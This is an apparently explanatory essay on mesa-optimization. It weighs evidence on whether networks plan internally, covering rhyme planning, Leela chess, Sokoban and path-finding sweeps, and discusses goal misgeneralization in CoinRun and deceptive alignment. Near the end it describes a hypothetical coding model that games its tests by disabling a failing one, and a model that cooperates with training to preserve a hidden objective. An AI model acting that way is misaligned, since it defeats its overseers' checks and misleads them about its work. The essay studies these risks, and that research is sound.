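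Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families on rhyming couplets. For example, a model might follow a line ending in "fright" with one ending in "night". Ma and Rui focused on the line break. If a model has already planned the rhyme by then, its activations there should contain the rhyme and influence the second line.

Probes suggested that this becomes more common with size. Ma and Rui compared how well a probe could predict the final word from activations at the line break and at the first word after it. The line break's advantage grew with scale in all three model families, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies, so a general ability to read future words from activations doesn't explain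 the result.

The interventions gave different results. Ma and Rui ran each model on a second prompt whose first line ended with a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They copied the activations from this run into the original run, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and counted how often the model completed the couplet with the new rhyme. The table gives results for some of the models when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer.

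| Model | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model made much use of the information at the line break. Around layer 30, the main influence on its rhyme moved from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of this information. When Ma and Rui changed only what those heads passed from the last word to the line break, the model adopted the new rhyme in 57% of couplets, compared with 63% when they replaced all the line-break activations in the most effective layer. The other models continued to rely on the last word.

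The interventions show planning at the line break in only one of the 14 models, Gemma, and not in a Llama model more than twice as large. Someone using only probes would conclude that this planning grows steadily with scale. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model uses the information that probes detect, but we can't tell from this comparison whether Gemma's design or its training made the difference. The exact percentages are uncertain because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts.

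Even for Gemma, the experiment tested only whether the second line ended with the new rhyme, not whether the earlier words led up to that rhyme. It therefore provides evidence for Hanna and Ameisen's first condition but not their second. A model could carry a rhyme sound forward from the line break and find a suitable word only when it reached the end.

### What each method can establish

These experiments use four kinds of evidence. A positive result means something different for each.

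| Method | What a positive result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems | The network has learned something that works beyond memorized cases | Whether it uses search or heuristics |
| Probe | The activations contain information about a future move or word | Whether the network uses that information |
| Intervention | Changing the information changes the output | Where the information came from, and whether the network compared options |
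| Reconstructed circuit | Which steps lead from input to output in the cases examined | How much of the network's behaviour those steps explain |

Negative results are also easy to misread, and none alone would justify concluding that a network uses only heuristics. A network can get a puzzle wrong even though an intermediate layer favoured the right move. A probe can target the wrong representation. An intervention in one place can have no effect because the network keeps the same information elsewhere, as most of Ma and Rui's models did at the rhyme word. A circuit diagram can omit the rarer cases in which a network does plan.

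Reconstructed circuits are the most informative evidence, but their value depends on how complete they are. Researchers could recognize path-merging in small transformers because they had traced how the networks combined information from layer to layer. In Leela, researchers have found important squares and attention heads, but nobody has worked out the full procedure that turns a position into a move. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits explain in some detail how a model chooses "an", but they cover only a choice between two articles.

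A network can represent a future word or move without comparing alternatives by an objective. To show that it does compare them, researchers would need to find several candidates inside the network with a score for each, as the FAR.AI talk proposed. They would then need to change one score and see whether the network switches to another candidate.

In Leela, Cruz's puzzles with two good lines come closest to this, and the competing routes in the Sokoban network come closer still. In language models, Hanna and Ameisen, and separately Ma and Rui, changed which word or rhyme a model was heading towards, but neither pair looked for rejected alternatives or scores attached to them.

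Finding such scores would not by itself reveal the objective. For example, Jenner asks whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing another goal that usually goes along with winning. He thought his team could not have told the two apart from their results, even though chess has simple rules and much stronger programs can supply the correct moves.

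## Whether toy tasks lack the pressure the argument needs

Someone who accepts the 2019 argument could say that the failed experiments reveal little about frontier models, because training small networks on artificial graphs may never have created the pressures that were supposed to produce search. This defence could mean any of four things: the tasks allowed shortcuts, the networks were too small, training gave too little feedback, or a forward pass allowed too few sequential steps. Each version leads to predictions that experiments can check.

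### Doubts about learning from toy models

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that findings from toy networks are unlikely to carry over to large models, because search in large models will probably be mixed with heuristics that work only in some contexts. It compares studying toy chess networks to learn how a future model might plan a takeover with studying how babies plan hand movements to learn how adults would plan a takeover.

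One commenter accepted this as an argument against applying results from toy models directly to complex systems, but thought that researchers who don't yet know how to study planning in a complex system should start with a simple one. One of the post's authors agreed that toy models are better than nothing, but no longer believed that understanding optimization in them would explain much about GPT-4.

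The post nevertheless makes predictions about toy networks. One concerns the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Dynamic programming solves it exactly by finding the best value for each smaller limit and building up from there. The post predicts that networks will use heuristics rather than rediscover such methods. A commenter expected a network with enough layers to learn dynamic programming, and the author said that finding it would change their view of mesa-optimization quite a bit.

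The post makes the same prediction for networks that solve mazes. It argues that a network without recurrence would have to store a repeated step separately in several layers, which wastes space. The path-merging transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* store a repeated step this way. Finding paths in graphs is similar enough to solving mazes that this result counts against the prediction, though it doesn't show that large models learn equally clean algorithms.

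### Shortcuts in the training data

If shortcuts explain the failures, a failing network should be using a rule that works on most of its training data, and it should learn to search once that rule stops working. The transformer that Saparov and colleagues trained on randomly connected graphs fits this prediction. Long searches were exponentially rare in its training data, and an identical network trained on balanced graphs learned path-merging.

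But networks also failed on the balanced graphs, where the data offered no useful shortcut. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned them fell towards zero. On the star-shaped graphs of Xu and colleagues, the only heuristic the networks learned was to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Useful shortcuts therefore don't explain the failures on either task.

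If shortcuts keep a small network from searching, they could do the same to a large one. Saparov and colleagues describe their training data as idealized and effectively limitless, and use it to estimate an upper bound on how well transformers can learn to search. Ordinary text and code contain many more shortcuts than balanced graphs do. Anyone who defends the mesa-optimization argument by blaming shortcuts for the failed experiments must therefore also claim that frontier training includes enough problems on which shortcuts fail. That is plausible for difficult mathematics and programming, but it needs separate evidence.

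### Networks that were too small

If model size was the problem, larger models should learn longer searches. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, increasing model size from 1.6 million to 32 billion parameters, a factor of 20,000, raised the greatest depth a model learned from three steps to five. The size of the graphs was not the obstacle, since GPT-4o learned graphs with ten branches of five vertices each (51 vertices in total), but none of the fine-tuned models learned graphs with two branches of six (13 in total).

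This weakens the size explanation but doesn't rule it out. The larger models were trained on far fewer graphs, and GPT-5.4 reached seven steps from a few examples in its prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also found that larger Qwen-3 models plan more effectively. Size evidently helps in some settings, but small network size isn't a sufficient explanation for a failed sweep.

Neither set of experiments includes the most important test of the explanation, which is to see what a model with billions of parameters learns from balanced graphs of many depths. Saparov and colleagues used graphs of mixed depth but stopped at about 60 million parameters. Xu and colleagues tested much larger models but fine-tuned each one on graphs of a single depth.

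### Too little feedback

If a network fails because training gives too little feedback, adding easier problems should let it succeed without any change to the network itself. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on star-shaped graphs with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The model could write out its reasoning and was rewarded only if its final path was correct.

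The training method gives the model several attempts at each graph and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average reward. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and there is nothing to strengthen. On graphs with three branches and paths three vertices long, the model began with a success rate of about 20%, so a group of five attempts contained a success about 67% of the time. With a success rate of one in 10,000, a group of five would contain a success for only one graph in 2,000.

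On graphs with ten branches and paths of ten vertices, the model never succeeded and never improved. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods meant to help when rewards are rare. Two score each intermediate step by whether it makes later success more likely, and the third encourages varied attempts. All three failed. One of the step-scoring methods failed because it based its scores on the model's own continuations, which never succeeded.

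Changing the training data worked. When half the training graphs had five branches and paths of five vertices, the same model also learned to solve the harder graphs, with around 85% accuracy. Training on the easier graphs alone gave around 65% accuracy on the harder ones.

The choice of easier graphs mattered. With two branches and five-vertex paths, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches and two-vertex paths, it learned to look up a single edge and never backtrack. Neither habit helped on the hard graphs. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds in equal parts, the model learned to solve the hard ones, so an experimenter doesn't have to know in advance which problems will help.

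This is the best support for any of the four explanations, because the researchers changed only the training data. However, they tested only one model, and it searched in writing, so the result applies only by analogy to search inside a forward pass. They expect larger models to get stuck the same way on harder graphs. If so, a small-model experiment could reveal a real obstacle but be misleading about how hard the graphs must be before a large model meets it.

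Xu and colleagues defend star-shaped graphs as a "lower bound on difficulty" because they are the cleanest case without heuristic shortcuts. They argue that failure even on these graphs tells us about the limits of training on final answers. But they note that real problems may contain denser signals that partly get around the obstacle. Star-shaped graphs are therefore simple to describe but unusually hard to learn, and failure on them doesn't imply failure on messier problems that reward partial progress.

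The feedback explanation is also limited, because a lack of easy examples can't be the reason for the failures in Saparov and colleagues' experiments. Their balanced graphs already mixed short and long searches in equal numbers, and most networks still failed once the graphs were large. Training on easy searches before hard ones might have helped, as it does in the proof in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*.

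### Too few steps in sequence

If learned search fails because forward passes are too short, failures should begin where a search needs more steps than the network has layers, and recurrence or written reasoning should remove them. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that the number of layers does matter. It proves that a one-layer transformer needs a width that grows roughly with the square of the number of vertices just to look up a vertex's only outgoing edge. With two layers, a width that grows nearly linearly is enough for a complete depth-first search, provided the network writes out each move.

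The same paper shows how to construct by hand a transformer with k layers, for k of three or more, that checks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead before each move. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be why Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer failed at four. The construction doesn't show that training would find those weights.

Success with written reasoning can mislead here, because it often changes two things at once. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write out each vertex, they gave them more steps in sequence and also feedback on every step. Other experiments help to separate these:

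| | Feedback only on the final answer | Feedback on written steps, or easier graphs added |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one forward pass | Xu and colleagues' small transformer learns three steps | The same design reaches six steps with two branches, after training that gradually removes the written steps |
| Written reasoning | Prakash and Buvanesh's model never succeeds on the hard graphs | Their model solves most of the hard graphs, and Xu and colleagues' language models solve twenty steps |

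Better feedback helped in both rows, and extra steps without it were not enough for Prakash and Buvanesh's model. The Sokoban network supports the explanation because it solves more levels when it has more time to compute, but it had already learned to plan before it got that extra time. The number of sequential steps seems to limit how far a network can search more than it determines whether training produces search.

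### How much one failed sweep should change a belief

A failed sweep is evidence against a hypothesis only if failure was more likely without it. Suppose the hypothesis is that capable models trained on varied tasks tend to learn search, and that a reader starts out 50% confident in it. If a failure had a 70% probability with the hypothesis true and 90% with it false, the reader's confidence should fall to

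0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 44%

If the hypothesis made failure only 30% likely, the hypothesis would have a probability of about 25% after a failure. All these numbers are illustrative. The table also gives the result of a success, whose probability is one minus that of failure.

| Chance of failure if the hypothesis is true | Chance of failure if it is false | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
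|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| 30% | 90% | 25% | 88% |

The four explanations matter because they change the first column. Shortcuts or a weak training signal, for example, would make failure likely even if the hypothesis were true. The same experiment can also be stronger evidence against one claim than against another. Saparov and colleagues' width sweep is weak evidence about whether frontier models search, since it varied width in small transformers on one task. It tested the narrower claim that extra capacity makes search easier to learn fairly directly, so something like the 30% row is more appropriate for that claim. The sweep used four runs per size and a single learning rate, which are reasons not to go below 30%.

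### Why several failures can count as one

The 44% calculation can't simply be applied again for every failed experiment, because the path-finding experiments are not independent. Four independent failures would lower 50% to about 27%, but Bachmann and Nagarajan, Frydenlund, Xu and colleagues, and Prakash and Buvanesh all used star-shaped graphs. Saparov and colleagues used different graphs, but also gave transformers a list of edges in random order. Rewriting those edges as English sentences changed only the format of the problems, so it didn't test a new kind of search.

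Suppose there is a 60% chance that toy tasks share an obstacle that makes every sweep fail, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Without the obstacle, each sweep has a 25% chance of failing if the hypothesis is true and a 75% chance if it is false. The overall probabilities of one failure are then the same as before, 70% and 90%, and one failure again leaves the hypothesis at 44%. But four failures leave it at 45%, slightly higher than after one. The later failures mainly make the shared obstacle more likely, and after all four its probability has risen from 60% to about 90%. The obstacle is no evidence about the hypothesis because it would stop networks either way.

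The real overlap is probably smaller than in this example, but some obstacles are shared. Frydenlund got the standard training method to work on star-shaped graphs by listing each branch's edges in order. A failure on a different kind of problem, such as knapsack or a board game, with a different training signal would add much more evidence than another run with new starting parameters, which guards only against bad luck.

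### The same standard for successes

How much a success on a toy task should count depends on the reason for dismissing a failure. If the task was so hard that networks would probably fail in any case, a success would be impressive. In the 70% row of the table, a failure subtracts six percentage points and a success adds 25, so it is consistent to give the success more weight.

The other way is to say that toy networks are too unlike frontier models for their results to matter. This is the position in the first row of the table, where a success changes nothing either. A reader who dismisses the path-finding failures for this reason would also have to discount the Sokoban network, which is smaller than many of the networks that failed and plays on a tiny board.

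Even if toy tasks count as evidence, how much the Sokoban result supports the hypothesis depends on how likely that result would be if the hypothesis were false. The network was recurrent, used the same weights for every square and was rewarded for every box, all of which make planning easier to learn. If success had an 80% probability if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false, it would raise 50% confidence in the hypothesis to only about 57%. The result is still good evidence for the more modest claim that training can produce a network that plans.

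In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans warn about errors in both directions. Their models learned invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, but could not name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps.

Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes, and neither worked. A model can look up the second fact only after it has found the first, so they trained one model to store the first fact in its earlier layers and the second in later ones. They also rewarded a model for representing the connecting person internally. Models did combine the two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact from pretraining.

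They call the first result a spurious failure, meaning that the artificial set-up may have caused it. Questions about real people risk a spurious success, because a model may have memorized the combined answer from its training data. The models included GPT-4o, so a toy experiment can mislead even when the model is large. The same caution applies to Xu and colleagues' results, because fine-tuning a large model on graphs of one depth doesn't resemble how it learned its other abilities.

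### What a defender would have to name in advance

The defence becomes unfalsifiable if a defender chooses the explanation after seeing the result. For example, a task with shortcuts often rewards partial solutions, and removing the shortcuts can remove those rewards too. A defender could then blame shortcuts for a failure on the original task and sparse feedback for a failure on the corrected one, so neither failure would count against the mesa-optimization argument.

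This defence is harder to make for Saparov and colleagues' larger balanced graphs. The data had no useful shortcuts and plenty of easy examples, and eight layers should have been enough for the searches required. Of the four explanations, only network size remains. A defender who relies on it should say how large a network would have to be, because otherwise they could give the same reply after every failed scaling experiment.

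A fair commitment would specify the task, the range of sizes, the training signal, the number of sequential steps and the result that would count as failure. For example, a defender could choose balanced graphs of mixed depth and networks from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, with depth increasing alongside width, a learning rate tuned for each size and at least ten runs per size. The defender would predict that the share of runs that learn a general search procedure rises with size. Someone who puts the chance of a flat result at 30% or less should then lower their confidence from 50% to about 25% if it happens.

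Critics should also commit to what evidence would count against their view. Xu and colleagues argue that the depth limit is unlikely to vanish suddenly in the strongest models, because prompting and fine-tuning reached similar depths in the models they could fine-tune, and GPT-5.4 got no further than seven steps even with examples. They also doubt that more training data alone would remove the limit, because performance drops sharply from one depth to the next and more data did not overcome this in the open models. They leave open whether the same limit applies outside planning. They could name a depth that would count against their view if a later model learned to reach it from final answers alone.

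A defender who distrusts toy tasks altogether can still make predictions about large models. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts a gradual increase, with a little mesa-optimization in GPT-2, more in GPT-3 and still more in GPT-4, and suggests that researchers might derive scaling laws for it. The Qwen-3 results fit a gradual increase. The rhyming experiments fit it less well. Ma and Rui found that information about a planned rhyme was easier to read from larger models in all three families, but only one of their 14 models clearly used it at the line break. Anyone predicting gradual growth therefore has to specify whether they expect growth in how easily such information can be read or in how much models use it.

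## Whether misaligned goals require internal search

Suppose the negative results carry over to frontier models, and those models rely mostly on heuristics. Whether that makes them safer depends on how much of the 2019 argument for danger requires search.

### From search to a wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-objective" for the objective that guides a mesa-optimizer's search and "base objective" for whatever training rewards. Their argument from search to danger has four steps.

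| Step | Does it need search? |
|---|---|
| The network searches over possible outputs or plans | Yes, by definition |
| It ranks them by an objective represented inside it | Search of this kind requires an objective, but a system can represent one without searching |
| The objective fits the base objective in training but differs from it elsewhere | No |
| In new situations, the network competently pursues its own objective | Search should make this more likely, but people disagree about whether it is necessary |

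The third step doesn't need search because training judges a network only by what it does. The 2019 paper writes this as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and π_θ is the policy that does best on the network's own objective, O_mesa. Training selects the θ whose policy does best on the base objective, O_base. It doesn't evaluate O_mesa directly, so all mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training score equally well.

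Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards a lit lamp. A network that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. The delay before each reward is evidence that the reward is for the lamp, but selecting networks by their behaviour can't tell the two networks apart. A third network that had learned to press any button it saw would get the same reward without any internal search.

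Redwood Research's *the behavioral selection model* applies similar reasoning to highly capable AI systems. People variously predict that these systems will pursue reward for its own sake, have a mixture of context-dependent habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction has the same justification, that such a system could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

Search matters more for the fourth step. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations because it computes its actions from that objective. They think the objective will often be a proxy that correlated with the base objective in training and takes less computation to pursue. For example, a child who cares directly about pain doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, as a child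 who cared only about spreading its genes would.

Penalties on computing time and network size both affect whether a network searches and which objective it searches by. A time penalty should discourage search, but it should also push any search that arises towards proxies that are quick to compute. Larger networks can represent the base objective more accurately, but Hubinger and colleagues also expected them to be more likely to search. If extra capacity doesn't make search easier to learn, as it didn't in the path-finding sweeps, larger networks keep their advantage in accuracy with less of that drawback.

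### Steering without comparing options

In *Selection vs Control*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that the 2019 argument's definition of an optimizer covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a system generates candidates, evaluates them and outputs the best. In control, a system acts on the world and uses feedback to steer, so it follows only one path.

A route planner does selection. It can estimate the travel times of a dozen routes and discard eleven before anyone drives them. A thermostat set to 20°C does control. It turns the heating on when the room is at 18°C and off once it is warm enough. After someone opens a window, it brings the room back to 20°C without ever comparing heating with waiting.

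The second step in the table doesn't strictly need search, since the thermostat has an explicit target without it. Demski gives the example of a guided missile, which may also use a simple model of the world to track its target, and calculate its steering from a formula without trying out alternatives. He wasn't sure how actual missiles work, but one like this would have no goal under the 2019 definition.

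Selection and control can also occur together, as when a chess program controls the course of a game by searching for each move. Demski admits he has no precise definition of either, and suggests that they may partly be two ways of analysing the same system.

In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher pursues an objective by running an internal optimization algorithm, such as planning. A mesa-controller is any trained network that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches, follows thermostat-like rules or has memorized useful interventions. Richard Ngo pointed out that this includes every highly competent policy. Demski therefore wanted to exclude "totally myopic" systems, such as one that answers questions well but doesn't steer the world in any particular direction. He was unsure how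 to define the term.

The Sokoban network is a mesa-controller under this definition, whether or not it counts as searching. Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* allows that training might select for control, so its case against inner search doesn't apply to mesa-controllers.

### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed that trained agents can learn the wrong goals. It defines goal misgeneralization, without mentioning search, as when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

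To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of what the agent does. One treats it as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as following a fixed policy with no goal. If τ is the record of the agent's situations and actions, the definition requires

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average, along with low reward. In other words, the observed behaviour has to be more probable if the agent has a goal. This is a test of behaviour, so an agent can pass it whatever algorithm it runs.

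Their main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, which vary widely in difficulty.

Langosco and colleagues trained feedforward networks, which carry no activations from one step to the next, to play the game from screen pixels. The networks earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the player could reach.

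In the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and competently reached the end. In training, moving right had worked exactly as well as moving towards the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall. The coin still had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

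The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization helped further. This variety helped because it separated the coin from the end of the level. General variety was not enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later agent that still learned the wrong goal after training for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin on the right. Task diversity may therefore push a network towards general procedures without pushing it towards the intended goal.

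A rule that keeps the player moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain most of this behaviour. The network could still have planned internally, since researchers have found plans inside a Sokoban network that also keeps no memory between moves. But the failure would look the same whether or not the network planned.

One finding counts against the agent having a single internal objective. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun they learned different proxies, with the critic assigning high value to a location and the actor learning to move in a particular direction. A mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense would choose its actions by its own measure of value, but here the actor's choices did not match the critic's value estimates.

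Other agents learned other proxies. One had trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) adds cases from outside reinforcement learning, including one in which a model picked up its task from a few examples. Its definition also drops the 2019 paper's assumptions about internal structure.

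### Whether heuristics fail in the same direction

These experiments establish that a network can competently pursue a wrong goal in a small environment, but no one has shown that these networks search. It is much less clear whether the same could happen at a dangerous level of ability.

In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett imagines a lunar lander that chooses its actions from a fixed list. If red ground is to one side, it adjusts its thrusters to move that way, and if red ground is directly below, it descends. This works in training because every landing pad is red. If a crater is red and the real pad is blue, the lander will steer competently into the crater.

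Evan Hubinger replied that simple examples like this may exist, but that a system would still seem to need optimization to have capabilities "robust enough to pose a serious risk". He said he was pretty uncertain about this.

Demski gives a reason he might be right. A network may learn one behaviour that is harmful in new situations, but unless it has organized its strategies around a represented objective, there is little reason to expect its other behaviours to go wrong in the same direction.

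As a rough illustration, suppose serious harm takes eight decisions in unfamiliar situations that all serve the same wrong goal. A network that works out each decision from that goal, and is right 90% of the time, will get all eight right about 43% of the time. If it instead relies on eight separate heuristics that each happen to serve the goal half the time, all eight will do so about 0.4% of the time.

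The second figure depends on the heuristics failing independently. In CoinRun they did not. A single proxy, moving right, had worked throughout training, so the agent made the same mistake in level after level. Much of the disagreement is about whether such proxies exist for broad tasks, or only for narrow ones like CoinRun, where the reward in training was always to the right.

Demski's argument is also more about represented objectives than about search. His guided missile represents an objective, and its corrections all steer it toward the same target, although it compares no options. Evidence against search therefore lowers the risk mainly insofar as it is also evidence against represented objectives. The path-finding experiments provide very little such evidence, because the researchers supplied the goal in the input.

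### Whether it matters what computes the behaviour

Demski favours the broader definition. He argues that equally effective mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. This is hard to dispute, but Hubinger doubted whether a system without search could be equally effective. Demski answers that realistic heuristics are not lookup tables. Training compresses them, and a simple strategy that works well on the training examples can generalize in the wrong direction.

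Search seems to matter most for deception. In deceptive alignment, a model cooperates with training in order to preserve a different objective, which seems to require thinking ahead about how training would respond. In "Selection vs Control", Demski thought that a controller without search might be severely misaligned but would not explicitly plan to turn on its developers. His later post suggests that a system could combine knowledge of its goal with knowledge of the world directly, much as we can use calculus to find the top of a curve without trying one point after another. If so, ruling out search would not rule out deception, though this is a theoretical possibility and not a finding about any network.

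A system can also get its search from subroutines. Barnett's agent could pick its responses from a fixed list and still call on powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger saw this as just optimization with an objective that depends on the situation, and he expected that researchers could read such an objective off the list fairly easily. Barnett thought that tools built to find a single well-defined objective would fail on such an agent, particularly if its list became long and nested.

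Language models make this possibility more practical because they can compare options in written reasoning or run a program that does so. Suppose a coding model has learned to treat passing tests as its goal. It could try a series of edits, test each one and keep any that pass, including an edit that disables a failing test. The search would happen in the written reasoning and the test runs, while the wrong goal could be a simple habit in the network. Finding no search inside a forward pass would therefore be little evidence of safety, although people could at least read the reasoning and the test records.

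### A preference that overrode the winning move

In the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues described in 2025, Leela's middle layers favoured winning moves, but a preference for safe play seems to have overridden them. This is a mild case of an unintended aim, and one in which researchers could look inside the network. Nobody programmed the preference, which presumably came from training, where safe moves are often good ones.

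The experiments suggest, but don't prove, that look-ahead found those moves. If it did, the part of the network closest to search served the intended goal, and the departure from that goal came from something more like a heuristic.

Nobody has shown whether the network represents safety as something to pursue or has only learned features that make quiet moves score higher. The puzzles are ordinary chess positions, so they don't test whether the preference would stay consistent in situations very different from those in the network's training.
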